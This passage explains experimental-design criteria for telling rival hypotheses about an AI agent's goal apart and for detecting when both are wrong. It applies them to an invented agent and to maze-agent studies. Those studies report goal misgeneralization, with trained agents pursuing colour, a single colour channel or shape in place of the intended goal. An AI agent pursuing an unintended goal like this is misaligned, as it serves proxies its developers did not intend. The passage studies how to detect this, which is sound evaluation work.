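The designs so far protect a single model. In *Robust discrimination designs*, Wiens extends this approach to two rival models, each of which the experimenter regards as at best approximately right. His main example, from chemistry, compares two models of the response to a concentration x. The Michaelis-Menten model gives V₀x/(K₀ + x), and the exponential model gives V₁(1 − exp(−K₁x)). Both curves rise steeply and then level off. The experimenter has twenty observations to allocate among fifty possible concentrations, from 0.1 to 5.0.

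Wiens first fixes each model's parameters. If neither model is exact, neither has true parameter values, so he picks a provisional "working response" and chooses the parameters that bring each model closest to it over the list. Here the working response is the exponential curve with both parameters equal to 1. The closest Michaelis-Menten curve has V₀ = 1.22 and K₀ = 0.91, and the two curves stay within about 0.04 of each other over most of the range.

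He then draws a neighborhood around each curve. It contains responses within a given radius of the curve, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps over the fifty concentrations. The departures must also be ones that small changes in the parameters could not absorb, since otherwise ordinary uncertainty about the parameters would count as misfit.

The next step is to find the least favorable pair, which is the two responses, one from each neighborhood, that are hardest to tell apart with the proposed tests. This pair has the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure behind the KL-criterion. Wiens gives a formula for the pair when outcomes are normal with equal variance. For other outcomes, a computer has to search for it.

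The best design makes this smallest divergence as large as possible. Wiens finds it by simulated annealing, a search that moves a few tests at random, keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse design to avoid getting stuck. The table gives his results for a noise variance of 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Radius of each neighborhood | Where the twenty tests go | Power |
|---|---|---|
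| 0 | all at 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 0, with at least six concentrations | 14 at 0.3, 4 close by, 2 near 5.0 | 0.71 |
| about 0.003 | 18 from 0.2 to 0.5, 2 at 5.0 | 0.65 |
| about 0.01 | 14 from 0.2 to 0.7, 6 from 4.7 to 5.0 | 0.54 |

Wiens treats the one-point design only as a benchmark, because nobody could estimate parameters from it. As the neighborhoods grow, the design spreads the repeated tests at 0.3 over distinct nearby concentrations and places others at the top of the range, where the two curves differ again. The last two powers are lower partly because they are for the least favorable pair, which is harder to tell apart, and partly because the tests are at different concentrations.

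Spreading the tests out protects against departures that fall in one place. At a concentration of 0.3, the rivals are about 0.043 apart, and two departures of nearly 0.01 each could close almost half of that gap if both fell there. If all twenty tests were at 0.3, the power would then drop to a little over 40%. When the tests cover ten concentrations, the same departures have to be spread over all ten, so they close less of the gap at each.

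With a straight line as the working response and much larger radii, of about 0.09 and 0.07, Wiens's design no longer repeats any concentration. It puts one test at each of the twenty concentrations from 0.2 to 2.1, and its power is 0.31. This robustness sacrifices a lot of power when the rivals are so similar. If the noise is large, the choice of design hardly matters. At a noise variance of 1, every design in the table has a power of 0.13 or 0.14, barely above the false-alarm rate.

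### Why an agent can fall outside both neighborhoods

Wiens requires that the two neighborhoods do not overlap, which he ensures by keeping the sum of their radii below the distance between the two curves. If they overlapped, a single response could belong to both, and no design could tell which rival it came from. In the Michaelis-Menten example with the larger radii, the sum is only about an eighth of that distance, so most of the space between the rivals lies outside both neighborhoods.

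He also assumes that the truth lies in one of the neighborhoods. He plans for a Neyman-Pearson test, which compares how probable the data are under each rival and chooses between them. The test has no third outcome for an agent that fits neither. The design therefore makes the choice between two roughly correct goals more dependable, but it doesn't test whether both fail.

In the marker example, the neighborhoods have to be small. A line with a slope of 0.4 is 0.23 from the closest flat line, measured as a root mean square over the range of brightness, so the radii have to add up to less than 0.23. The agent whose effort is 3 + 0.4x − x² is 0.30 from the closest straight line and even farther from any flat one, so it is outside both neighborhoods however the tester divides the 0.23 between "box" and "marker". The test would still tend to choose "marker", because the agent's effort has more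 slope than "box" allows.

A misfit can also fall inside a neighborhood and be counted as a fit. The S-shaped response 2 − 0.4x + 0.8x³ is 0.13 from a flat line. If the tester puts a radius of 0.13 around "box" and a smaller one around "marker", the agent counts as roughly "box", although its effort is 0.8 standard deviations higher at the brightest marker than at the dimmest. That classification may be right for a tester who considers such differences unimportant, but it hides them from one who wants to discover them.

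Larger neighborhoods tend to produce more distinct test situations, but Wiens's procedure places them at or near the points where the rivals differ. For "box" against "marker", the tests cluster toward the two ends of the range, where a curved line looks much like a straight one. A tester who wants to know whether both goals fail has to add tests elsewhere and run a separate check.

### When growing confidence moves the tests

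Designs that discriminate well are often poor for prediction, so Wiens also proposes a sequential procedure that gradually changes its aim. After each observation it calculates r, twice the logarithm of how much more probable the data are under one rival than under the other. The sign of r shows which rival the data favor, and its size determines a weight

κ = √(2Φ(√|r|/2) − 1),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next test goes where the weighted sum

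(1 − κ) × (gain in discrimination) + κ × (reduction in the favored model's prediction error)

is largest, after allowing for departures within the neighborhoods. When r is near zero, κ is near zero and the tests continue to separate the rivals. When one rival is far ahead, κ approaches 1 and the tests go almost entirely to improving its predictions.

The weight κ rises quickly as the data begin to favor one rival. When the data are only 1.65 times as probable under one rival as under the other, r is 1 and κ is 0.62. When they are 7.4 times as probable, κ is 0.83. κ is not a share of the budget, because the two gains have different units, but a weight this high seems hasty on such thin evidence. Wiens says he chose the square root in the formula after studying his simulations.

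Those simulations began with ten roughly equally spaced observations and then added thirty more, one at a time. When the noise was low, the procedure identified the correct model early, and κ then approached 1. More noise sometimes delayed this but didn't prevent it. In every case, one of the two rivals had generated the data. In an earlier example of a sequential design that only discriminates, Wiens drew the data from a straight line that neither rival can match. At a concentration of 0.1, the line's height is 0.36, while the closest Michaelis-Menten curve is at 0.08. He reports where the tests were placed but not whether the data could have shown that both models were wrong. His procedure wasn't designed to test this.

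r measures relative support, so if both rivals are wrong but one is closer to the truth, r usually keeps growing as tests accumulate, and so does κ. Suppose the rivals are again non-nested, with "box" depending on distance from the door, but the agent ignores distance and its effort is 3 + 0.4x − x². After twenty tests spread evenly over both features, r averages about 1.1 in favor of "marker", which corresponds to a κ of 0.63. Noise could still put either rival ahead. If "marker" leads, the procedure starts placing tests where they estimate its line more precisely, which with small neighborhoods means near the two extremes of brightness. Each of these tests adds another 0.16 to r on average. After forty of these tests, r is about 7.5 and κ about 0.91, although "marker" is just as wrong as before.

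The twenty initial tests are then the tester's main protection against misfit, and by Bischoff and Miller's theorem they provide about a third of the best guarantee. With the other forty at the extremes, a statistical test aimed at the curve would detect it about 79% of the time, but the procedure doesn't include one. If the agent behaves oddly only between brightness 0.2 and 0.4, about two of the initial tests and few or none of the later ones fall in that band, whereas spreading all sixty evenly would put six there.

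The neighborhoods don't solve this, because their radii stay the same however badly both models fit. To save computing time, Wiens calculates the possible departures once, from the initial design, and then shuffles them at random for later steps. The procedure uses incoming scores to update the rivals' parameters, but never to estimate how the true response departs from the models.

An earlier method by Sinha and Wiens, which Wiens describes in *Robustness of Design*, does learn from the misfit, but handles only one model. After each batch, the experimenter estimates the departure from the model by smoothing the gaps between the scores and the fitted curve, then chooses the next tests to reduce the prediction error that this departure would cause. Sinha and Wiens tried it on an exponential model when the true response was either exponential or Michaelis-Menten. A tester with two rival goals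 could smooth the gaps for each in the same way. If both sets of gaps showed a pattern too large for noise to explain, the sensible next step would be to keep κ low and run tests where both goals fail, even when r strongly favors one.

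## Criteria that score precision, bias and lack of fit together

Wiens's minimax designs limit how much a misfit harms the fitted line, but they aren't built to detect the misfit. Other statisticians have added detection to the design criterion, alongside the precision of the estimates and, in later versions, their bias. They all start with the terms that the model might have left out.

### A prior for the missing terms

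DuMouchel and Jones (1994) divided a model's terms into primary terms, which the experimenter intends to fit, and potential terms, which the experimenter thinks might matter but probably don't. *Generalized Bayesian D criterion for single-stratum and multistratum designs* (2018) explains that there are usually too few tests to estimate both groups at once. The experimenter therefore adds prior information about the potential terms. In an example from SAS's software manual, *Bayesian Optimal Design*, there are 20 tests for seven two-level features, but the model with every main effect and every pairwise interaction has 29 terms, too many for 20 tests to estimate.

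The prior says that each potential coefficient is normally distributed around zero, with a variance of τ² times the noise variance. It says nothing about the primary coefficients. Let X₁ be a table with a row for each test and a column for each primary term, and X₂ the same for the potential terms. The experimenter then maximizes

det(X₁ᵀX₁) × det(L + I/τ²), where L = X₂ᵀX₂ − X₂ᵀX₁(X₁ᵀX₁)⁻¹X₁ᵀX₂.

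The first determinant is the D-criterion for the primary terms, which rewards precise estimates. L measures how much of the potential terms the primary terms cannot account for, so the second determinant rewards tests that would expose a missing term. I is the identity matrix, and I/τ² represents what the experimenter already believes. The smaller τ² is, the less there is to learn about the missing terms.

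In the marker example, the line is primary and a curve in x² is potential. L is then the noncentrality of a curve of one standard deviation, which is 60p(1 − p) when a share p of the sixty tests is at brightness 0 and the rest are split between the ends. The criterion becomes, apart from constants,

(1 − p)[60p(1 − p) + 1/τ²].

With τ² = 1, the best design puts 19 or 20 tests in the middle, close to the 20/20/20 allocation. With τ² = 1/16, it puts 13 there. These two values of τ² are the default prior variances in the statistics program JMP, which uses one or the other depending on the kind of term. JMP's *Optimality Criteria* describes the underlying values as empirically determined. If τ² is below 1/60, the best design puts no tests in the middle. A tester who expects any curve to be that small therefore runs 30 tests at each end and cannot find out whether the expectation was wrong.

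Many Bayesian designs maximize expected information gain, the average amount by which the results will reduce uncertainty about the parameters. For linear models with normal noise of known size, this gives the same designs as DuMouchel and Jones's criterion. The expected gain about the curve alone is ½ log(1 + τ²L). When τ² = 1, this is zero for a 30/30 split and 1.33 for a 20/20/20 split.

A Bayesian calculation protects a tester against surprises only if the prior allows for them, because a departure that the prior leaves out adds nothing to the expected gain. To allow for them, the tester can divide the range of brightness into ten equal stretches and give each one a potential term that raises or lowers effort in that stretch only. If the prior variance is large, the criterion is then roughly proportional to the product of the numbers of tests in the ten stretches, which is largest with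 six tests in each. Wiens reached the same even spread by planning for the worst case.

### A third part for bias

Goos, Kobilinsky, O'Brien and Vandebroek added protection against bias in *Model-robust and model-sensitive designs* (2005). Ruggoo and Vandebroek (2003), in *Two-stage designs robust to model uncertainty*, describe the criterion from an earlier version of that paper. With p primary and q potential terms, the experimenter minimizes

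−(1/p) log det(X₁ᵀX₁) − (α₂/q) log det(L + I/τ²) + (α₃/q) log det(AᵀA + I).

The weights α₂ and α₃ set the importance of lack of fit and of bias relative to precision. A is the alias matrix, (X₁ᵀX₁)⁻¹X₁ᵀX₂, which shows how far each missing term would shift each fitted coefficient. With α₃ = 0 and α₂ = q/p, the formula reduces to DuMouchel and Jones's criterion.

Before applying it, the experimenter rescales the terms so that they are uncorrelated over the region of interest. For the marker, the bias part then becomes the logarithm of

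1 + (45/4)(c − 1/3)²,

where c is again the average of x² over the tests. This is Box and Draper's bias error divided by its smallest possible value.

Giving weight to the bias part makes it harder to tell rival goals apart. With a large prior variance, α₂ = 1 and α₃ = 0, the best allocation is 18, 24 and 18 tests at −1, 0 and +1. If the noise level is known, as in most of the earlier examples, the tester detects a slope of 0.4 about 67% of the time and a curve of one standard deviation about 97% of the time. Raising α₃ to 1 changes the allocation to 13, 34 and 13, which gives a line that predicts better on average when the agent's response is curved. However, the chance of detecting the slope drops to 53%, and the chance of detecting the curve stays at 97%.

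*Response surface designs for the detection of model inadequacy* compares designs meant to detect lack of fit with D-optimal and minimum-bias designs, for polynomials in one and two variables. It reports that one type of detection design generally had much lower variance than the minimum-bias designs, less bias than the D-optimal designs, and more power to detect lack of fit than either.

Ruggoo and Vandebroek apply the three parts at different times. They plan the first batch of tests for precision and lack of fit, with a large weight on lack of fit, and leave out bias. From the results, they calculate the probability of each combination of potential terms. They use those probabilities to plan a second batch that combines precision with a large weight on bias. In their simulations, the two batches together had much smaller bias errors than standard designs.

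That order suits an experimenter who will fit the primary terms regardless of the results. If the first batch has shown that neither goal fits, a tester would do better to use the second batch to explore the misfit than to reduce its effect on a fitted line that no longer means much.

Their prior also needs care when applied to agents. It follows a common assumption in industrial experiments that a feature with no straight-line effect seldom has a curved one. For a feature outside the primary terms, a curved effect has a prior probability of 0.2 if the straight-line effect is present and 0.002 if it is absent. But an agent that prefers a middle distance from the door, and dislikes near and far equally, shows a curved effect of distance with no straight-line effect.

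### Repeats and pure error

The criteria so far assume that the noise level is known, or at least that it is estimated equally well under every design. In practice the tester has to estimate it, usually from the scatter of the scores around the fitted line, which includes any misfit. With one test at each of sixty evenly spread brightnesses, an agent whose effort is 3 + 0.4x − x² would give an estimated noise variance of about 1.09 instead of 1. The tester has no second estimate to compare it with, and would most likely mistake the extra 0.09 for noise.

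Pure error, the estimate from repeated tests, avoids this problem. With n tests in t distinct situations, it has n − t degrees of freedom. A model with p coefficients, including the constant, leaves t − p degrees of freedom for lack of fit. Gilmour (2021), in *Multi-Objective Optimal Design of Experiments*, argues that tests and confidence intervals should use pure error because nobody can measure the bias in the other estimate.

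Gilmour and Trinca (2012) built this into the choice of design in *Optimum design of experiments for statistical inference*. The size of a confidence region depends on how precisely the data determine the coefficients, but also on how well the repeats determine the noise. Their DP-criterion, in which P stands for pure error, therefore minimizes

Fᵖ / det(XᵀX).

Here X is the table of terms in the fitted model and F is the cut-off of the F-distribution with p and d = n − t degrees of freedom. The cut-off is very large when d, the degrees of freedom for noise, is small. For a single coefficient at the 5% level, it is 161 when d = 1, 18.5 when d = 2, 6.6 when d = 5 and 5.0 when d = 10, compared with 3.8 when the noise is known.

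Gilmour's slides include an experiment on cassava bread, with three ingredients and 26 runs. The fitted model has ten coefficients, which leaves 16 degrees of freedom. The D-optimal design leaves 9 of them for estimating noise and 7 for testing misfit, and has a DP-efficiency of 87%. The DP-optimal design leaves 15 for noise and 1 for misfit, and has a D-efficiency of 94%. In another example, with five variables and 30 runs, the D-optimal design has no repeats, so its DP-efficiency is zero. The DP-optimal design has 9 degrees of freedom for noise and none for misfit, so the experimenter could estimate the noise well but couldn't test whether the model fits.

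Bagmar, Bari and Latif (2017), in *Comparing robustness properties of optimal designs under standard and compound criteria*, mention the same danger. Gilmour and Trinca's remedy was a compound criterion, which Gilmour writes as

E₁^κ₁ × E₂^κ₂ × E₃^κ₃ × E₄^κ₄.

E₁ is the efficiency for a joint test of all the coefficients, E₂ for separate tests of each, and E₃ for estimating them without any test. E₄ is t/n, the number of distinct situations divided by the number of tests, and its purpose is to keep a check for lack of fit possible. Bagmar and colleagues give E₄ a weight of 0.2 and put the other 0.8 on E₁ or E₂.

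The ratio t/n is a crude score. Egorova points out in *Optimal Design of Experiments for Multiple Objectives* that it is highest when there are no repeats, although a lack-of-fit test is then impossible. It also ignores where the situations are, so twelve brightnesses crowded near the two ends of the range score the same 20% as twelve spread across it. Gilmour describes this component as a solution "for now" and lists better criteria for testing lack of fit as further work.

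### Three brightnesses or twelve

In the marker example, the tester could run 20 tests at each of three brightnesses or 5 at each of twelve. The table compares these plans, with the brightnesses evenly spaced from −1 to +1 in both. Some figures are slightly lower than in the earlier examples because the tester here estimates the noise from the repeats.

| | 3 brightnesses, 20 tests each | 12 brightnesses, 5 tests each |
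|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom for misfit | 1 | 10 |
| Degrees of freedom for noise | 57 | 48 |
| Chance of detecting a slope of 0.4 | 70% | 48% |
| Chance of detecting a curve of one standard deviation, general test | 95% | 33% |
| The same curve, test aimed at it | 95% | 75% |
| Chance of detecting effort two standard deviations higher between 0.2 and 0.4, general test | none | 76% |

Having 48 rather than 57 degrees of freedom for noise hardly matters, because the cut-off for a single coefficient is about 4.0 in both cases. Even fifty distinct brightnesses would leave ten degrees of freedom for noise, so sixty tests of a straight line can cover many brightnesses before there are too few repeats to estimate the noise.

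One of the two causes of the drop from 95% to 33% is the placement of the tests. A curve is easiest to detect with tests at the middle and the ends, but the twelve-brightness plan has most of its tests elsewhere. This alone lowers the chance of detecting the curve to 75%, even with a statistical test aimed at it.

The rest is due to dilution, because with twelve brightnesses the averages can depart from a line in ten independent ways instead of one, and noise affects all ten while a curve affects only one. If the noise level is known, the general test's cut-off rises from 3.8 to 18.3. To have an 80% chance of detection, the curve then needs a noncentrality of about 16 instead of 8, so it must be about 44% deeper.

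In return, testing twelve brightnesses gives the tester some chance of noticing patterns nobody thought of, such as the unusually high effort between 0.2 and 0.4. Twelve is the better choice if such a pattern is a serious possibility. A tester who mainly suspects a simple curve should use three, or perhaps four or five in case the curve is S-shaped.

### All three scores, with repeats

Egorova and Gilmour (2022), in *Optimal response surface designs in the presence of model contamination*, combine pure error with separate parts for precision, lack of fit and bias. They leave out the constant, which is seldom of interest. Let M be the information about the p remaining primary coefficients. The experimenter minimizes the product of

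- [F₁ / det(M)^(1/p)]^κ₁, for precision;
- [F₂ / det(L + I/τ²)^(1/q)]^κ₂, for lack of fit;
- [exp(E log(1 + B)) / det(M)]^(κ₃/p), for mean squared error.

F₁ and F₂ are cut-offs of the F-distribution, with p and q degrees of freedom for the terms and n − t for noise, so the first two parts reward repeats. B is the squared bias that the missing terms cause in the estimates, relative to the estimates' own noise, and E is an average over the prior. This third part has no cut-off and doesn't reward repeats.

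A company that makes food supplements for animals used a criterion of this kind to design an experiment on whether it could slightly lower the recommended doses of three supplements. It suspected that the effects might level off above a certain dose. The experiment used 36 cages in two blocks of 18. The fitted model had slopes, curves and pairwise interactions, and ten third-order terms were treated as potential, meaning that they might matter but were left out of the model. With equal weights and τ² = 1, the design had 14 degrees of freedom for estimating noise and 11 for testing lack of fit. Its efficiencies were about 89% for precision, 90% for lack of fit and nearly 100% for mean squared error. The company ran this design and, according to the paper, drew useful conclusions.

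*MOODE* (Koutra, Egorova and colleagues, 2024) presents software for finding such designs and applies it to the same problem without the blocks. The table lists weights and efficiencies in the order precision, lack of fit, mean squared error.

| Weights | Efficiencies | Degrees of freedom for noise | Degrees of freedom for misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 100%, 67%, 99% | 22 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 77%, 100%, 90% | 14 | 12 |
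| 0, 0, 1 | 73%, 80%, 100% | 9 | 17 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 89%, 101%, 96% | 16 | 10 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 94%, 89%, 100% | 17 | 9 |

An efficiency can exceed 100% because the search doesn't always find the best design to compare with. Giving lack of fit a weight of only 0.2 raises lack-of-fit efficiency from 67% to 89% and lowers precision by 6%. The design chosen only for mean squared error has the most degrees of freedom for misfit, but it has a lower lack-of-fit efficiency than the design chosen for lack of fit, because it has fewer repeats and its extra situations are not the ones that best reveal third-order terms.

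For the marker, with a curve as the potential term, equal weights and τ² = 1, Egorova and Gilmour's criterion puts 23 tests at each end and 14 in the middle. If the noise is known, the tester would then detect the slope 77% of the time and the curve 91% of the time. The criterion of Goos and colleagues, also with equal weights on its three parts, puts 13 tests at each end and 34 in the middle. The two criteria differ mainly in what they count as bias. When the tests are symmetric, a missing curve shifts only the line's height, and Goos and colleagues penalize that shift while Egorova and Gilmour leave it out. Only the slope matters for telling "box" from "marker", so Egorova and Gilmour's criterion fits the tester's problem better.

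The two criteria also define a coefficient's true value differently. For the S-shape 2 − 0.4x + 0.8x³, Egorova and Gilmour measure bias as the distance from −0.4, the slope at the center of the range. After the rescaling that Goos and colleagues use, bias is the distance from 0.08, the slope of the line closest to the S-shape over the whole range. A tester who wants to know how the agent responds to brightness overall probably wants the second definition.

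A design can have a high lack-of-fit efficiency and still provide only a weak check for misfit. In another of Egorova and Gilmour's examples, forty tests cover five features at three levels each. The fitted model has 21 coefficients, and there are 30 potential terms. With equal weights and τ² = 1, the design has 10 degrees of freedom for noise and 9 for misfit, with efficiencies of 79%, 84% and 93%. With τ² lowered to 1/30, the same weights give a design with a lack-of-fit efficiency of 94%, but it has 18 degrees of freedom for noise and only 1 for misfit.

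Such a design has 22 distinct situations for 21 coefficients, which leaves one degree of freedom for lack of fit, so a test can reveal only one combination of the 30 potential terms. The score is high because the criterion adds 1/τ², which is now 30, for every potential term, whether or not the tests could reveal it. Every design gets the same addition, so a good check scores only slightly better than a poor one. Under τ² = 1, the same design's lack-of-fit efficiency is 48%. A tester should therefore look at the degrees of freedom, and calculate the chance of detecting a few specific misfits, before trusting the efficiency.

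### Agents that never vary

Some agents always do the same thing in the same situation, such as a trained network that picks its highest-scoring action in a simulation with no random events. The tester learns nothing from repeating a test on such an agent, and the repeat uses up a test that could have gone to a new situation.

Misfit is also much easier to find. Different efforts at two brightnesses refute "box", and three efforts that don't lie on a line refute "marker", with no statistical test needed. The other 57 tests can show what the agent does instead. Sixty evenly spaced brightnesses are about 0.034 apart, so at least one test falls within any wider band where the agent behaves oddly. Twelve brightnesses tested five times each are 0.18 apart and could miss a band five times as wide.

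Criteria based on pure error lead to the wrong plan here. If no situation is repeated, the cut-offs F₁ and F₂ are infinite, so a plan with sixty different situations scores zero for both precision and lack of fit. The tester should drop the cut-offs, or simply spread the tests out. Hardly any real agent's effort will lie exactly on a line, so the tester also needs to ask how wrong the line is, rather than whether it is wrong, and decide in advance how large a gap would count against a goal.

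A few identical results are weak evidence that an agent never varies. An agent that takes the box 95% of the time in a room will take it in all of five tests about 77% of the time. It makes sense to spread repeats over many situations, since an agent may be consistent in one room and undecided in another. If the agent has that 95% tendency in every room, two tests in each of ten rooms reveal the variation 63% of the time, compared with 64% for twenty tests in a single room, which cover only that room.

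The repeats also have to be independent. Rerunning a simulation with the same random seed reproduces the same random events, so the results will match even if the agent's behavior is highly variable. Conversely, if the agent's starting position changes between tests and nobody records it, its effect looks like noise. A tester who records the position can treat it as another feature of the situation and may find that the agent was predictable.

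## A maze agent: colour, shape, or neither

The box-and-marker agent is invented, so nobody has to discover what attracts it. Researchers who trained a real agent to find an object in a maze faced a similar choice between two explanations of its behaviour, colour and shape, and neither was complete.

Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agent ran past the coin, trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 tests, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They concluded that it had generalized by colour.

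Training could not have settled the question, because a yellow line satisfies both goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

### One channel of the image

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first checked what the agent could see. The software shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels across before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the line in about half and the gem in about a fifth. If the agent always took the gem when it couldn't see the line, then taking the gem 89% of the time overall would mean taking it only about 78% of the time when the line was visible.

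They built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and pure colours, which cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes. This let them train over 1,000 agents and run more than 10 million test episodes. For the main comparison, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes.

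Most of these agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Neither explanation accounts for this, because red and green both differ from yellow and the line had the same shape in both tests.

The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it goes to the gem and seems to prefer yellow.

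Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this idea by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offering them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines also helped to predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56).

The channel explanation is therefore better than the first two, but it leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have also learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel. They expected no misgeneralization, but when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued each. The researchers say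 they cannot explain this.

### Which pairs the criteria would have chosen

Neither study used any of the design criteria. The rest of this section reconstructs, with simplified predictions, how each family of criteria would allocate sixty tests on one such agent.

Even an agent with a firm preference sometimes touches the wrong object first by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens with an invisible object, which the agent touched first about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference. The table gives the probability of reaching the first object in each pair before the second, on a black background. The channel columns assume that an agent ignores shape and has no preference between two objects that are both visible in its channel.

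| First object, second object | "Colour" | "Shape" | Green channel | Red channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem, red line | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Yellow gem, green line | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Yellow line, green gem | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Green line, red line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Under the T-criterion for yes-or-no outcomes, every test goes where "colour" and "shape" disagree most. Testing the yellow gem against a red line and testing it against a green line are equally good for this. If the tester puts all sixty tests on the red line, an agent using the green channel behaves exactly as "colour" predicts. But that agent picks the gem 80% of the time against the red line and only 50% of the time against the green line, so if the tester puts thirty tests on each, the thirty against the green line would contradict "colour" about 95% of the time. Splitting the tests tells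 the rivals apart just as well, so a tester should never settle such a tie by using only one of the pairs.

The DT-criterion is also meant for estimating how strongly colour and shape attract the agent. Suppose that the log-odds of choosing an object depend on one weight for being yellow and another for being a line. Estimating both weights requires at least one more kind of pair, such as a yellow line against a red line. The DT-criterion never uses a green line against a red line, because these differ in neither yellowness nor shape, so the choice between them gives no information about either weight. The T-criterion doesn't use that pair either, because both rivals predict even odds for it. Yet Ramanauskas and Şimşek used this pair to test the channel explanation directly.

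Suppose a tester reserves half of sixty tests for checking whether all the rival hypotheses are wrong, and green is on the list of colours to test. Yellow, red and green lines and gems make six objects and fifteen pairs. The tester runs two tests on each pair and uses the other thirty where the rivals disagree. Eight pairs include one green object and one yellow or red one, which gives sixteen tests. An agent that follows "colour" would choose the green object nine or more times in about 6% of cases, and an agent that uses the green channel would do so in about 85%. But a tester would only think to make that comparison if they already suspected green, and a general check of all fifteen pairs would be much weaker.

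Without green objects, the list has only four objects and six pairs, and the green-channel agent behaves like "colour" in all six. The even-spread theorem gives no protection here because its guarantee covers only the situations on the list.

Wiens's robust discrimination allows for each rival hypothesis being slightly wrong and chooses tests for the versions that are hardest to tell apart. An error that affects only one pair does less harm if the tests are divided between pairs, so if the errors are small, the tester would run thirty tests with the red line and thirty with the green. This split can reveal an agent that follows the green channel, but only if the tester also checks whether the agent behaves the same way in both pairs. *On Robust Hypothesis Testing with respect to the Hellinger Distance* (2025) describes a similar test, with a region of nearby distributions around each hypothesis.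 If the probabilities under the two hypotheses are 0.8 and 0.2, the midpoint is 0.5. A red-channel agent, which is indifferent between the gem and the red line, would fall in the gap between the regions, but the test would still assign it to one of the two hypotheses.

The tester also has to keep each agent's results separate. If half the agents use the green channel and half the red, the green line wins about 50% of the tests overall, which is what both "colour" and "shape" predict. One test on each of sixty agents therefore can't reveal the split. Two tests on each of thirty agents would reveal it about 65% of the time, because an agent with a preference makes the same choice twice 68% of the time, compared with 50% for one without. If the tester is interested in only one agent, twenty tests with the two lines detect its preference about 80% of the time.

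### How much a single choice reveals

The KL-criterion is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much a yes-or-no test is expected to reveal, in units called nats. The probabilities below are invented.

Suppose one rival predicts that the agent will take an object with probability 0.9 and the other predicts 0.1. Each test then carries

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 nats.

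Three tests, decided by majority, identify the right rival about 97% of the time, and five do so about 99% of the time.

Now suppose that both rivals predict 0.9 in some other situation and the true probability is 0.6. A test there says nothing about which rival is better, and against their shared prediction it carries

0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31 nats,

less than a fifth as much. (The order matters because, as *KL-optimum designs* (2012) notes, the measure is not symmetric. With 0.9 as the truth and 0.6 as the prediction, it would be 0.23.) The tester needs about thirteen tests in that one situation to have an 83% chance of noticing that the agent takes the object too seldom.

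Five tests are enough to choose between the rivals here, whereas detecting a slope of 0.4 in the marker example took nearly all sixty. The other 55 can go to situations where the rivals agree. When rival hypotheses make sharply different predictions, a tester should therefore reserve most of the budget, perhaps nine tenths, for finding out whether all of them are wrong.

Even with 55 tests, a tester who doesn't know which situations to check can easily miss that both rival hypotheses are wrong. Suppose the agent's probability drops to 0.6 in a fifth of the situations where both hypotheses predict 0.9. If the tester runs one test in each of 55 situations and rejects both hypotheses after ten or more surprises, the chance of detecting the problem is about 38%. Running thirteen tests in each of four randomly chosen situations raises that chance to about 44%, with cut-offs strict enough to keep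 the total false-alarm rate below 5%.

A larger departure is much easier to find. If the true probability is 0.1 where both rivals predict 0.9, each test again provides 1.76 nats of evidence, and one or two tests per situation are usually enough. This favors testing many situations once or twice each when the tester mainly fears drastic misbehavior, and repeating tests in fewer situations when a moderate shift would matter.

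The maze falls between these cases. Suppose an agent picks the object its goal favours with probability 0.8 and the other object with probability 0.2. A choice between a yellow gem and a red line then gives, on average, 0.83 nats of evidence for telling "colour" from "shape". Both hypotheses predict even odds between a green line and a red line, so if the agent is actually following the green channel, that choice gives, on average, 0.19 nats of evidence against both.

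### Testing every pair

Researchers can now run far more than sixty tests on a simulated agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to pursue objects of various colours and shapes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then tested each agent on every possible pair from a list of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. Each agent therefore ran 27,600 episodes, spread evenly over the list. Wiens's theorem recommends roughly this plan for finding a misfit of unknown form.

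Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found, so a preference for colour is evidently not a general rule. The agents were drawn most strongly to crosses and least to black, the colour of the maze walls. Goals learned early in training also persisted after the agents had moved on to a second goal. Each agent was trained with only one seed, so the study can't show how much an agent's preferences would change if its training were repeated.

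Brown and Young were mainly trying to predict preferences from training, but their results contain something close to a lack-of-fit test. For each agent, they fitted one model in which an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and another that gives every object its own value. They again used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's predictions were from the observed choices. The average divergence was 0.125 for the colour-plus-shape model and 0.092 for the model with separate values, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all outcomes are equally likely.

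The difference of 0.033 is the part that no combination of colour and shape values can reproduce. The second model has more parameters and would fit somewhat better by chance, but with 27,600 episodes per agent, the extra parameters account for less than 0.001 of the difference. So adding up colour and shape values describes these agents fairly well but misses an effect that chance doesn't explain.

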